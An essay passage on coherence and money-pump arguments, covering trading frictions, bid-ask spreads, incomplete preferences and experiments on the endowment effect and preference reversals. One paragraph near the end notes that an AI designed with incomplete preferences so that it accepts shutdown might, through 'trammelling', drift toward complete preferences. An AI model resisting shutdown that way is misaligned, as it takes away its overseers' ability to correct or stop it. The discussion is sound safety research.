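An agent suffers a strict loss only if it had some use for what it gave up. Preferences that never fall as the agent gets more of a good don't guarantee this. Someone who doesn't care about money at all has such preferences, because another dollar never makes them worse off, yet they could pay $2 or $2,000 for nothing and be no worse off. Alice had a use for the apples between 3.125 and 5, but not for those between 5 and 8. A good beyond the point of satiation can still serve as a measure of value if the agent can exchange it for something it wants, as Alice could with her surplus apples.

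Some goods are useful only in combination. Suppose Alice wants fruit only for salad, and each bowl takes 5 apples and 1 orange. Her final holdings make exactly one bowl. Three more apples wouldn't help without more oranges, nor would another three-quarters of an orange without more apples. Extra fruit never makes her worse off, but at this point she can gain only by getting more of both.

If she can split her trades, she has still wasted something, because one of the rearrangements described earlier would have given her 6 apples and 1.5 oranges, enough for 1.2 bowls. The rearrangement has to give agents like her more of every good they combine, so a gain in only one good may not be enough.

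#### Finding the measuring stick

To use any of these results, an observer must know at least one good that the agent always wants more of. This is hard to learn from the agent's choices alone. If the agent cares about nothing, every good has a price of zero and every offer is worth zero, so any list of acceptances and refusals fits.

Suppose Alice also refuses to give away three apples for nothing. This rules out a negative price for apples, and with it the explanation that she hates fruit. But her three trades require −3*a* ≥ 0, so the price of an apple must be exactly zero, and therefore so must the price of an orange. She could be a fruit lover who trades badly, or someone who doesn't care about fruit and happened to refuse.

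Choices can show how much an agent wants one good compared with another. The assumption that it wants at least one of them needs other evidence, such as what the agent says it wants or the fact that people need to eat. Economists who look for inconsistencies in shoppers' purchases also have to assume that shoppers always want more of something.

In a review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, John Wentworth appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims tend to want the same resources because they are useful for almost anything. He argues that an agent's trade-offs with these resources can reveal its preferences over everything else, at least if the agent has a significant impact on the world. This is plausible for money held by a hospital or a growing firm. It is less convincing for a retired person who has more money than they will ever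 spend, and it doesn't apply well to goods like apples.

### Whether the loss is bad for Alice

Said Achmiz, another commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, questions whether the loss is bad by Alice's own standards. He supposes that she prefers more fruit to less but has circular preferences. She clearly ends up with less fruit, but it makes no sense to say that she has lost utility, because no utility function fits circular preferences. Asking her to compare the holdings doesn't settle the matter either. She prefers 8 apples and 1 orange to 5 apples and 1 orange because it is more fruit, but she went from the first holding to the second through a series of trades that she regarded as improvements.

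Achmiz notes that if she can compare any two holdings, she can't directly prefer each to the other. She directly prefers 8 apples to 5, and only the chain of trades implies the reverse. But he sees nothing in her preferences that makes the direct comparison more authoritative than the chain. He thinks someone who calls the outcome obviously stupid is mainly expressing how attractive they find the rule she has broken.

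Achmiz is right that the argument can't show that less fruit is worse for Alice unless she already prefers more. Yudkowsky stipulates in the example that Alice would rather have more of each kind of fruit, other things being equal. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a similar limit in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, saying that such arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their preferences.

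But the assumption is mild, because it concerns only holdings that differ in the amount of something Alice wants. It doesn't require her to compare apples with oranges. Many people who trade in circles would find the assumption hard to deny. The job candidate in *Money-Pump Arguments* chose the assistant professorship over the full professorship because it paid more, so the $60 in bribes is a loss by the candidate's own standards.

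A related objection arises if we read Alice's ratios as statements of indifference. If 4 apples are exactly as good as an orange, and an orange is exactly as good as 2 apples, then 4 apples are exactly as good as 2. By combining enough trades like these, Alice could conclude that any amount of fruit is as good as any other. Losing three apples would then give her no reason to change her ratios. Her ratios do conflict with her wish for more apples, but she could resolve the conflict by giving up either that wish or one of the ratios, and it isn't obvious why she should give up a ratio.

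One reply is that people don't draw this conclusion. Someone with two contradictory beliefs doesn't believe everything, even though everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic. Similarly, someone who pays slightly different prices for the same thing on two occasions still cares about losing their savings. When people notice that two of their preferences conflict, their other preferences usually help them decide which to give up.

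Suppose a prizewinner can choose among (A) five lovely plates, (B) the same five plus ten ugly ones, and (C) five plain ones. The prizewinner prefers B to A because it has more plates, and prefers C to B and A to C because the average plate is nicer. If each switch costs 25 cents, going from A to B to C and back to A leaves the prizewinner with the original plates and 75 cents less. The start and finish are easy to compare because they differ only in money.

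Free disposal also shows which of these preferences to drop. Option B includes the five lovely plates, and the prizewinner can throw away the ugly ones, so B is at least as good as A. Since A is better than C, it was a mistake to prefer C to B. The mistake came from judging the plates by their average quality.

This reply won't persuade someone who has thought about all three preferences and stands by each of them. Achmiz's objection still holds for such people, although there are probably few of them.

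In his second footnote, Yudkowsky answers the objection that a money pump merely moves a penny from one person to another, which need not be bad. He suggests thinking of the penny as the time spent swapping pizzas in a circle, which no one else gains and which an effective agent could sometimes have used to get other things it wants. This doesn't answer Achmiz, because wasting time is bad for an agent only if it has something it would rather do.

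Time is still a better measure of loss than apples or pennies, since almost anything a person might want to do takes time. But losing a little time doesn't always matter. Someone stuck at a station with nothing to do loses little by trading pizzas in a circle for an hour, and might enjoy it. If Alice has other plans for the afternoon, though, her three trades lose her the time she spent at the market as well as the three apples.

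## Trading costs, price gaps and refusals to trade

A greengrocer who pays 2 apples for an orange and charges 3 for one has two exchange ratios, but nobody can exploit the difference, because anyone who sells the grocer an orange and buys it back loses an apple. If Alice instead sells an orange for 2 apples and buys one for 3, a counterparty can buy her orange, sell it back to her and gain an apple.

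Both of the grocer's trades make sense if an orange is worth anywhere from 2 to 3 apples. Alice's sale makes sense only if an orange is worth at most 2 apples, and her purchase only if it is worth at least 3, so no single value justifies both.

However, the grocer can still waste something by refusing offers. Suppose the grocer won't buy an orange for 2.2 apples and won't sell one for 2.8. The first refusal implies that an orange is worth at most 2.2 apples, and the second that it is worth at least 2.8, so no supporting prices exist. The grocer would have gained 0.6 of an apple by accepting both offers.

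*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example in which a single refusal is wasteful. Someone assigns probabilities that add up to only 0.9 to all the possible results of a coin toss. They can swap an apple for 1.1 apples, which they will receive whatever the result. They value the 1.1 apples at 0.99 of an apple, so they refuse and miss a free tenth of an apple.

A gap between buying and selling prices can also protect someone with inconsistent probabilities, like the buyer who paid 60 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 70 cents for one on tails. If this person pays 15 cents less for each ticket and charges 15 cents more, the pair costs $1 and the sure loss disappears, even though the probabilities still add up to 130%.

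### How much friction protects Alice

Trading costs can protect Alice from being pumped even if she never changes her ratios. Suppose a counterparty loses a share *c* of what they receive in each trade, perhaps because some of the fruit gets bruised on the way. They give 2 apples for Alice's orange and have 1 − *c* of it left to sell. She gives 3(1 − *c*) apples for that, and after the second loss the counterparty has 3(1 − *c*)² apples. The counterparty ends up ahead only if this is more than 2, so the pump fails once *c* reaches 1 − √(2/3), or about 18.4%. Starting with 2 apples, the counterparty ends with 2.43 if the loss on each trade is 10% and 1.92 if it is 20%.

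The closer together Alice's ratios are, the less friction she needs.

| Alice sells an orange for | Alice buys an orange for | Loss per trade that stops the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 apples | 4 apples | 1.3% |
| 2 apples | 3 apples | 18.4% |
| 2 apples | 4 apples | 29.3% |

Other costs, such as the time it takes to walk to the market, are the same whatever the size of the trade. If each trade costs the counterparty *F* apples, buying *n* oranges from Alice for 2 apples each and selling them back for 3 brings in *n* apples and costs 2*F*, so the pump is profitable only if *n* is greater than 2*F*. Unlike a 20% loss, which stops the pump at any size, a fixed cost of 5 apples per trade would protect Alice only from people who trade 10 oranges or fewer at a time.

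Alice's holdings also limit the size of the trade. If she has 8 apples, she can buy at most 2⅔ oranges, and selling them back would leave her with 2⅔ fewer apples than she started with. A cost of 1⅓ apples on each of the two trades is therefore enough to make this pump unprofitable. Her ratios may also change if she trades away most of her apples, as Karim's did when he gained or lost free time.

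### Prices that fit inside every gap

With two goods, the grocer is safe if the selling price is at least as high as the buying price, but with three, checking each pair separately isn't enough. Suppose the grocer also trades plums and will swap them directly for oranges, at rates that change from Monday to Tuesday.

| Good | Grocer buys at | Grocer sells at |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, both days | 2 apples | 3 apples |
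| Plum, both days | 0.4 apples | 0.6 apples |
| Orange, Monday | 4 plums | 6 plums |
| Orange, Tuesday | 8 plums | 9 plums |

On Monday, the grocer's prices are consistent with valuing an orange at 2.5 apples and a plum at 0.5 apples. An orange is then worth 5 plums, which is between 4 and 6.

On Tuesday, each pair of prices still looks safe by itself. But if an orange is worth at most 3 apples and a plum is worth at least 0.4 of an apple, an orange is worth at most 7.5 plums, and the grocer pays 8. A counterparty can sell the grocer an orange for 8 plums, sell those plums for 3.2 apples, and buy an orange back for 3 apples, gaining 0.2 of an apple. Since the pump takes three trades, a loss of only about 2.1% on each would stop it.

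*Martingale and Arbitrage in securities markets with transaction cost* (Jouini and Kallal, 1995) proves the corresponding theorem for financial markets. Investors can sell a security at its bid price and buy it at a higher ask price. If costs are proportional to the amount traded, arbitrage is impossible exactly when some path of prices between the bid and the ask is a martingale. The expected future price on such a path always equals the current one, under some probabilities that don't rule out any possible event.

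*Price functionals with bid–ask spreads* (Jouini, 2000) notes that the original theorem concerned claims that pay out in cash. *Transaction Costs in Financial Models* (Bouchard and Jouini, 2010) describes a version for markets where traders can swap many assets directly, such as currency markets. Such a market is safe from exploitation only if it has a consistent price system, a single set of prices whose ratios all fall inside the gaps between buying and selling rates. The grocer's rates allow such a system on Monday but not on Tuesday.

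One direction of the proof is easy. In a frictionless market with prices inside the gaps, a trader would pay no more for anything than in the real market, and would receive no less for anything they sold. So if there is no free profit in the frictionless market, there can't be any in the real one. The converse needs a separation argument like the one in the frictionless theorem. For a finite list of fruit trades, it is the same theorem applied only to the offers that the grocer accepts.

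If the grocer paid 7.5 plums for an orange on Tuesday, the pump would break even, and it would become profitable if the gaps narrowed at all. Bouchard and Jouini therefore favour a stricter condition, under which a market would still be safe if its costs fell slightly. The condition requires prices that fit strictly inside every gap, except where trade is already free.

Many price systems often fit inside the gaps, so ruling out arbitrage gives only a range of possible prices for an asset. This range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose someone sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a set price. According to Bouchard and Jouini, the seller's cheapest way to be certain of covering the option is usually to buy the share and hold it, which costs far more than options sell for.

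#### Fixed costs in financial markets

Jouini, Kallal and Napp (2001), in *Arbitrage and viability in securities markets with fixed trading costs*, consider costs that stay below some limit however much an investor trades. These include a flat brokerage fee, a tax on entering a foreign market, and the opportunity cost of spending time on one market instead of another. In their example, one asset is always worth 1, and a second costs 1 today and will be worth either 1 or 2 tomorrow.

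Without costs, an investor could sell the first asset, buy the second, and have a chance of making money with no risk of loss. Any fixed cost removes this opportunity, because the investor has to pay it even if the second asset is still worth 1 tomorrow. Buying more of the second asset doesn't help, since the gain in that case is still zero.

Suppose instead that the second asset will be worth at least 1.01. A large enough purchase now covers any fixed cost, so an investor who has to pay a fixed cost of 100 makes a certain profit by buying more than 10,000 units. But if buying and selling the asset each cost 0.5% of its price, no purchase of any size makes a certain profit.

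Jouini and colleagues show that a free profit remains possible with fixed costs only if, without those costs, it would exceed some positive amount in every possible outcome. The supporting prices can therefore be zero for some outcomes, whereas the frictionless theorem requires them all to be positive. In the original example, the prices of both assets are consistent with a price of 1 for money in the bad outcome and 0 for money in the good outcome.

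### Why costs don't prevent waste

Trading costs make a money pump harder to run because someone has to carry out each trade and pay for it. They don't hinder a rearrangement in the same sense, since it doesn't need to be carried out.

Suppose a hungry stranger buys Alice's orange for 2 apples, and another stranger, who has too many oranges, sells her one for 3. Alice has lost an apple, even if trading costs are too high for anyone to profit from making both trades with her. If she also has to pay half an apple for each trade, she has lost 2 apples. Higher costs protect her from pumps, but they also increase what she loses when she happens to make both trades.

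Costs can have the opposite effect when a rearrangement adds trades. The grocer missed a gain of 0.6 of an apple by refusing to buy an orange for 2.2 apples and sell one for 2.8. If each trade costs the grocer 0.3 of an apple in handling, the grocer lost nothing by refusing. The offers, net of these costs, are (−2.5, +1) and (+2.5, −1) in apples and oranges, and both refusals are consistent with a price of 2.5 apples for an orange.

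For the same reason, an agent with a single exchange ratio can appear to have two. Suppose Alice values an orange at 2.5 apples but loses 10% of whatever she receives. She will give at most 2.25 apples for an orange and won't sell one for less than about 2.78. Similarly, Bouchard and Jouini report that investors who face proportional costs and trade optimally typically have a range of holdings within which they don't trade.

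Fixed costs also make accepting only part of an offer less worthwhile, as the cost of premises did when Robert considered funding part of option B.

### Incomplete preferences

People may refuse to trade in either direction even when trade is free, because they can't decide how two goods compare. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. She would gladly give a matchstick for 100 marbles, but she can't decide whether to accept four matchsticks for two marbles. She still can't decide if the offer rises to five matchsticks. If she had been indifferent to the first offer, the extra matchstick would have persuaded her. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

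A range of exchange ratios can represent Mira's preferences. For example, she might value a marble at anywhere from a third of a matchstick to 3 matchsticks, with no single ratio in the range being correct. If she trades only when the offer is good at every ratio in the range, she will give at most a third of a matchstick for a marble and won't part with one for fewer than 3. Like the grocer, she is safe from pumps, because any one ratio in the range would justify all the trades she accepts.

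In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield considers it reasonable for people to keep what they have when they can't compare the alternatives. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to help explain the endowment effect, in which people demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

Mira can still miss out by refusing. She is also stuck if someone offers her 4 marbles for 2 matchsticks.

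| Mira's decision | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | 5 | 5 |
| Gives only 2 marbles for 4 matchsticks | 9 | 3 |
| Gives only 2 matchsticks for 4 marbles | 3 | 9 |
| Accepts both offers | 7 | 7 |

If she refuses both offers, she has two fewer of each good than she could have had. The two refusals have no supporting prices, since one implies that a marble is worth at least 2 matchsticks and the other that it is worth at most half a matchstick. If she knows that both offers are coming, she has a clear reason to accept them. If they come a year apart and she expects neither, her refusals are reasonable, because accepting one offer could have left her with 3 marbles or 3 matchsticks and no way to trade back.

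#### A coin flip between the two offers

Lederman asks whether Mira should let a coin flip decide which of the two trades she makes. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which seems a good reason to flip the coin. But she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has now, so it is hard to see why she would prefer a gamble between them.

Lederman derives a conflict from assumptions that seem harmless. Mira doesn't mind risk, and each additional marble or matchstick matters as much to her as the last. She should therefore be indifferent about whether to roll a four-sided die that could gain her 4 matchsticks, lose her 4 matchsticks, gain her 4 marbles or lose her 4 marbles. If she also gets 4 of one good whenever she loses 4 of the other, the game is better for her, so she should want to play.

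In two of the four results, she now gains 4 marbles and either keeps her matchsticks or loses 4 of them. Since she doesn't mind risk, this is as good to her as gaining 4 marbles and losing 2 matchsticks. In the other two, she gains 4 matchsticks and loses 2 marbles on average. The improved game is therefore as good to her as the coin flip, so she should want the coin flip too, even though she prefers neither of its results to what she has.

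We could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the principle that lets us replace part of a gamble with something equally good, or by accepting that Mira may prefer a gamble without preferring any of its prizes. Lederman has doubts about both responses, and uses the term "nuclear option" for the claim that rational preferences must be complete.

#### Committing to accept some trades

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing in advance to accept some trades it would otherwise refuse. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both toppings and David ranks it above both. John would therefore veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni, even though the two swaps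 together would get them from mushroom to pepperoni.

John could agree to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David allows some from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the right probability of allowing each swap, they will have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

Mira could use a similar method if both of her offers kept recurring. If they came equally often, she could accept them all and gain two of each good from every pair of offers. If offers of matchsticks came twice as often as offers of marbles, she could accept half of the matchstick offers at random.

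Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that refusing to trade in either direction need not be wasteful. He was right that nobody can take anything from an agent just because it refuses. The later argument is about gains the agent misses, and it depends on what the agent expects to be offered. Wentworth and Lorell recognize that John and David may not find an agreement that suits them both if they have different beliefs about future offers. Mira has the same problem if she doesn't know whether she will ever be offered marbles, since she could run out of them by accepting offers of matchsticks.

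### Remembering refused options

Mira can lose something if she picks arbitrarily when she is stuck instead of keeping what she has. She might give 2 marbles for 4 matchsticks, then 5 matchsticks for 2 marbles. She ends up with 4 matchsticks and 5 marbles, one matchstick fewer than she started with, even though neither trade went against her preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims that a compelling money-pump argument exists against incomplete preferences.

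In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that preferences like Mira's don't force her to make both trades. She can adopt a rule never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she had given up a bundle of 5 matchsticks and 5 marbles, she would refuse any trade that left her with 4 matchsticks and 5 marbles.

If Mira can always keep what she has and her preferences are transitive, this rule never stops her from making a trade she wants. Suppose the rule forbade such a trade because she had once turned down something better than the new holding. She would then also prefer what she turned down to her current holding, so the rule would already have kept her from ending up with that holding. When options can disappear, including the option of keeping what she has, Thornley's argument also assumes that she knows what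 choices are coming and can plan for them.

The rule prevents Mira from trading her way to a loss, but it doesn't require her to accept both of the offers in the table. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply to Wentworth and Lorell, proposes a stronger rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent chooses a complete plan that is acceptable now and was not worse, at any earlier point, than another plan that is still acceptable. If Mira knows about both offers, she may accept one or both, but she can't refuse both, because seven of each good is better than five. The paper proves that agents who follow this rule avoid sure losses and don't miss sure gains, including in a wide range of decisions under uncertainty.

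A rule like this is more complicated than using consistent exchange ratios, which would give the same result without requiring Mira to remember what she had refused. But to settle on one ratio, she would have to treat a comparison as settled when, by her own account, it isn't. Keeping a record of past refusals may be a reasonable way to avoid that.

Another objection is that an agent's past choices may rule out so many options that it starts to act as though its preferences were complete, which is known as trammelling. This matters in AI safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that are willing to shut down when people ask them to. If a system's preferences became complete over time, the design might stop working.

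The reply compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. It picked one of two acceptable plans and is carrying it out. If the agent meets options it had never thought of, its past choices can settle some comparisons, but the reply proves that others will always remain open. These results show that the preferences can stay incomplete. They are less reassuring if we care mainly about behaviour, because an agent that picks a plan once and follows it may act much like one that preferred that plan all along.

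### Counterparties who know more

An agent with a clear exchange ratio may still refuse to trade at it, because the other person might know more than the agent does. In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky warns against offering to buy and sell bets at the same price in real life. A better-informed trader can choose which side to take, so their choice is evidence about the bet.

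Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and you trade tickets that pay $1 if it rains. One in ten of the people who approach you already knows whether it will rain, and the others buy or sell at random. Out of every 100 people before a rainy day, the 10 who know will buy, and so will 45 of the others. Before a dry day, 45 out of 100 will buy. If someone wants to buy a ticket, the chance of rain is therefore 55%, and if someone wants to sell you one, it is 45%. You will lose money on average if you charge less than 55 cents for a ticket or pay more than 45.

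If you bought and sold at 50 cents, you would lose an average of 5 cents on each ticket, even though your price was consistent and nobody could force you into a sure loss. Consistent ratios don't protect you from people who know more about the goods. A stranger eager to swap 1.1 apples for one of yours, for example, may know that theirs have worms. Yudkowsky avoids this problem in his version of the swap by stipulating that the offer is credible.

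Suspecting that someone knows more than you do is a good reason to refuse their offer, unless you can also accept a second offer that cancels the risk of the first. If one person will charge you 48 cents for a ticket that pays out if it rains, and another will pay you 52 cents for an identical ticket, you can accept both offers and keep 4 cents, whatever either of them knows about the weather.

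## Experiments on trading and valuation

The greengrocer keeps a gap between buying and selling prices to make a living. People who have never run a shop show a similar gap for a coffee mug within minutes of receiving it.

### Mugs and tokens

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs that cost $6 at the university bookstore to half of a class of 44 Cornell students. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. Trades took place at the price where supply met demand, and only one of the four rounds counted. Since the mugs went to alternate seats, the owners should have liked mugs no more than their neighbours did, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands.

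The students had already practised trading tokens, each worth a fixed sum of cash that differed from student to student. After trading the mugs, they traded boxed pens with a price tag of $3.98.

| Good | Expected trades per round | Actual trades | Median buying price | Median selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | Same as selling price | Same as buying price |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $2.25 to $2.75 | $5.25 |
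| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $0.75 | $1.75 to $2.50 |

Friction is an unlikely explanation, because if the forms had confused the students, or trading had been too much trouble, they would have traded too few tokens as well. Bargaining habits don't explain the gap either. In another experiment, with 59 students, the researchers drew the price at random so that nobody could influence it. The students traded six mugs instead of the expected 14.5, and the median prices were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

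Like the grocer's gap, this one is in the direction that a counterparty can't exploit. A counterparty who sold a student a mug for $2.25 and bought it back for $5.25 would lose $3 each time.

A student with both a buying and a selling price could still miss out by refusing offers, as the grocer did. But no student in the experiment could refuse both a purchase and a sale, because each one either bought or sold mugs in all four rounds. The inconsistent ratios come from comparing two halves of a class. Random assignment makes this comparison good evidence of how one person would behave in both roles, but it doesn't show that any student missed a gain.

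#### Sellers and choosers

Karim's exchange ratio changed because his holdings changed, but that doesn't explain the mug valuations. Kahneman and colleagues divided 77 students into sellers, buyers and choosers, who had no mug and could take either a mug or a sum of cash. Sellers and choosers faced the same two outcomes, going home with the mug or with the money. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. When the researchers repeated this with 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

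So no single ranking of final holdings fits both groups. The researchers attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Sellers see the mug as a potential loss, while choosers see it as a potential gain.

They also describe an experiment by Knetsch that involved no money. In a class where everyone had been given a mug, 89% kept it when offered a Swiss chocolate bar in exchange. In a class that started with the chocolate, only 10% switched to the mug. In a third class, which could choose freely, 56% took the mug. Like Mira with her marbles and matchsticks, people tended to refuse the swap in either direction.

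Fungibility limits how large the gap between selling and buying prices can get. Nobody feels a loss when they swap a $5 bill for $6, and Kahneman and colleagues expect owners not to be reluctant to sell when they can easily buy a perfect substitute for less. If a stall outside the classroom sold the same mugs for $4, a student who was holding out for $7 could sell at $5, buy another and keep a dollar. The researchers expect this reluctance mainly for things people own for their own use and can't easily replace, such as tickets to a sold-out event.

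### Experienced traders

Four rounds of trading didn't narrow the gap for mugs, but years of trading may narrow it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied two real marketplaces and found that the endowment effect faded as people gained experience. This could mean that trading teaches people to ignore what they own, or that people who already ignore it trade more. List ran an experiment to separate these explanations and concluded that experience itself plays a significant role. The traders who showed no significant endowment effect made at least six trades a month, typically over several years.

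These traders don't become easier to money-pump when the gap between their buying and selling prices disappears. Someone who buys and sells at the same price is also safe from money pumps, and misses fewer gains from trade.

In some laboratory studies the gap shrinks much faster, perhaps partly because of the auctions they used. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that many of these studies used second-price auctions. The price is the second-highest bid when people are buying, which is above most bids, and the second-lowest asking price when they are selling, which is below most asking prices. If people simply drift towards the last price they saw, bids rise, asking prices fall and the gap closes.

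Loomes and colleagues describe ten-person auctions for mugs in which Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found evidence of this drift. In second-price auctions, buying prices rose over the rounds and selling prices fell. In ninth-price auctions, where the price is below most bids and above most asking prices, buying prices fell and selling prices rose. If the students had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the type of auction shouldn't have affected how their prices changed.

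Some other mistakes also persist despite experience. In an earlier study by List, professional dealers in sports cards showed a "more is less" effect, which Loomes and colleagues class as a violation of dominance. This bears on monotonicity because even people who trade for a living don't always value a larger bundle more.

### Prices that disagree with choices

An agent is open to a pump if it will buy something at a high price, swap it for something it likes better, and sell that for less. Lichtenstein and Slovic, two psychologists, found that many people's answers about bets fit this pattern. Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a male student about two of the bets in one of their experiments:

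- Bet A gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student had chosen B over A all three times he was asked, but he had priced A at 500, 650 and 550 points, and B at 400 each time. After he declined to change any of these choices or prices, Lichtenstein talked him through a money pump.

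| Step | Bet A | Bet B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys A | +1 | 0 | −550 |
| He swaps A for B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| He sells B | 0 | −1 | +401 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −149 |

He noticed after the second step that he was losing money, but agreed to the third anyway. After seeing the whole cycle, he accepted that his answers were inconsistent and thought he might change something. But he still preferred B and thought 399 was too low a price for A. The interview took place after the experiment and no real points changed hands, so it shows that someone can agree to every step, but not that he would have paid.

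#### How common the pattern is

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews the experiments that followed. Researchers call bets like B "P bets" for their high probability of winning, and bets like A "$ bets" for their large prizes. The usual reversal is to choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

In the first experiments, published in 1971, this reversal happened in 42.5% of choices when people named the lowest price at which they would sell an imaginary bet, and the opposite reversal happened in 3.1%. With real payoffs, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. The pattern also appeared among gamblers who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

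These percentages probably overstate how many people a counterparty could pump. The counterparty must first sell the person a $ bet, so the pump depends on how much the person would pay for it. Someone who wouldn't sell Bet A for less than 550 points might also refuse to pay 550 for it, as the mug owners' behaviour suggests. When the 1971 experiments asked for buying prices, the usual reversal fell to 27.1% of choices. Even that may be too high, because in the last step the person sells the P bet, and they may demand more for it than they would pay.

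People who reverse their preferences in this way don't necessarily have circular preferences like the job candidate's. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) trace the pattern mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize. People focus more on the size of the prize when they price a bet than when they choose between options. If that is right, the student might have chosen 401 points over Bet A even though he priced the bet at 550, and in that case a pump that relied only on his choices would fail.

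Another possibility is that people weren't trying very hard. According to Braga, the economist Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers cost subjects about 0.6 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was the one that counted. The bets themselves were worth $1.67 to $3.85 on average. Braga objects that this is only the smallest possible cost, because the calculation takes the price of the P bet as the true value of the $ bet, and the true value may be lower. If subjects overpriced the $ bet by twice as much as the calculation assumes, the expected cost is four times as high.

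In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier data and found that incentives to answer truthfully bring choices and prices closer together. With those incentives, a model of people who have stable preferences but make errors fits the data as well as any model could. Random errors are harder to exploit with a money pump because a counterparty can't rely on someone to repeat them.

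### Trading against inconsistent subjects

A money pump makes inconsistency more expensive because the agent loses the full difference between the two prices in every cycle. Experimenters have used money pumps to test whether people change their answers when they start losing money. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) brought arbitrage into the study of preference reversals. Chu and Chu (1990) followed with *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*.

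Loomes and colleagues report that Chu and Chu made subjects whose choices and prices were inconsistent carry out the cycle of trades and lose money. When the same bets came up again, the subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided being exploited on new pairs of bets.

The subjects had stated the prices and choices themselves, but they had to make the trades, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted each step voluntarily. Someone who can refuse may stop as soon as the second trade looks suspicious.

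Loomes and colleagues report work by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which what people learned from being pumped carried over to imaginary lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The main effect was to lower the value people put on $ bets. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money. People may therefore just become warier of long shots, rather than learn a general rule about consistency. That wariness would be enough to correct the overpricing that exposed them to the pump.

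#### Markets without a pump

Loomes and colleagues tested whether ordinary repeated markets also reduce individual inconsistencies when nobody trades against them. Repeated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which a counterparty can't exploit, but it did not reduce preference reversals, which a counterparty might be able to exploit.

One reason could be that markets correct only the mistakes that lose people money. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to you and you bid $6 for it. If the price is $5, you lose a dollar and have a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $3, you still gain, and if it is $7, you don't buy, so in neither case do you learn that your bid was too high. A money pump removes this protection by making you pay your mistaken price.

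### Labelled money

The couple with a holiday fund and a credit card debt did not treat their dollars as interchangeable. In *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption* (2017), Johannes Abeler and Felix Marklein tested whether a label alone can have this effect. They gave some restaurant guests a voucher towards the whole bill and others a voucher of equal value for drinks. Guests would normally have spent more than the voucher's value on drinks, so both vouchers let them buy the same meals. Guests with the drinks voucher spent more on drinks than those with the general voucher.

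This is a failure of fungibility, but it doesn't show that anyone wasted money, because the guests may have enjoyed the extra wine as much as whatever they gave up for it. Abeler and Marklein therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which the goods were worth set amounts of money to the participants, so one way of dividing the budget earned the most. Labels still changed how people spent the budget, especially people with weaker mathematical skills, and people who followed the labels earned less.

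This loss comes from a missed rearrangement, not a money pump. To take the money, a counterparty would need a way to profit from the label, such as buying something at a low price in one kind of money and selling it to the person at a higher price in another.

### Refusing to set a price

Some people object to naming any exchange ratio, particularly between money and lives. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants read that Robert, a hospital administrator, could pay for a boy's expensive liver transplant and save his life, or spend the money on other hospital needs. They disapproved if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after thinking for a long time than if he decided quickly. But when he had to choose between two children, they respected him more for taking his time.

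The participants were judging someone else's decision and had no budget of their own, so their refusal to compare lives with money didn't waste any lives. Robert would waste lives if he followed their advice and always paid for the child in front of him. Their disapproval is also a friction, because an administrator who might lose his job for closing a transplant program has a reason to keep it open that a list of dollars and lives leaves out.

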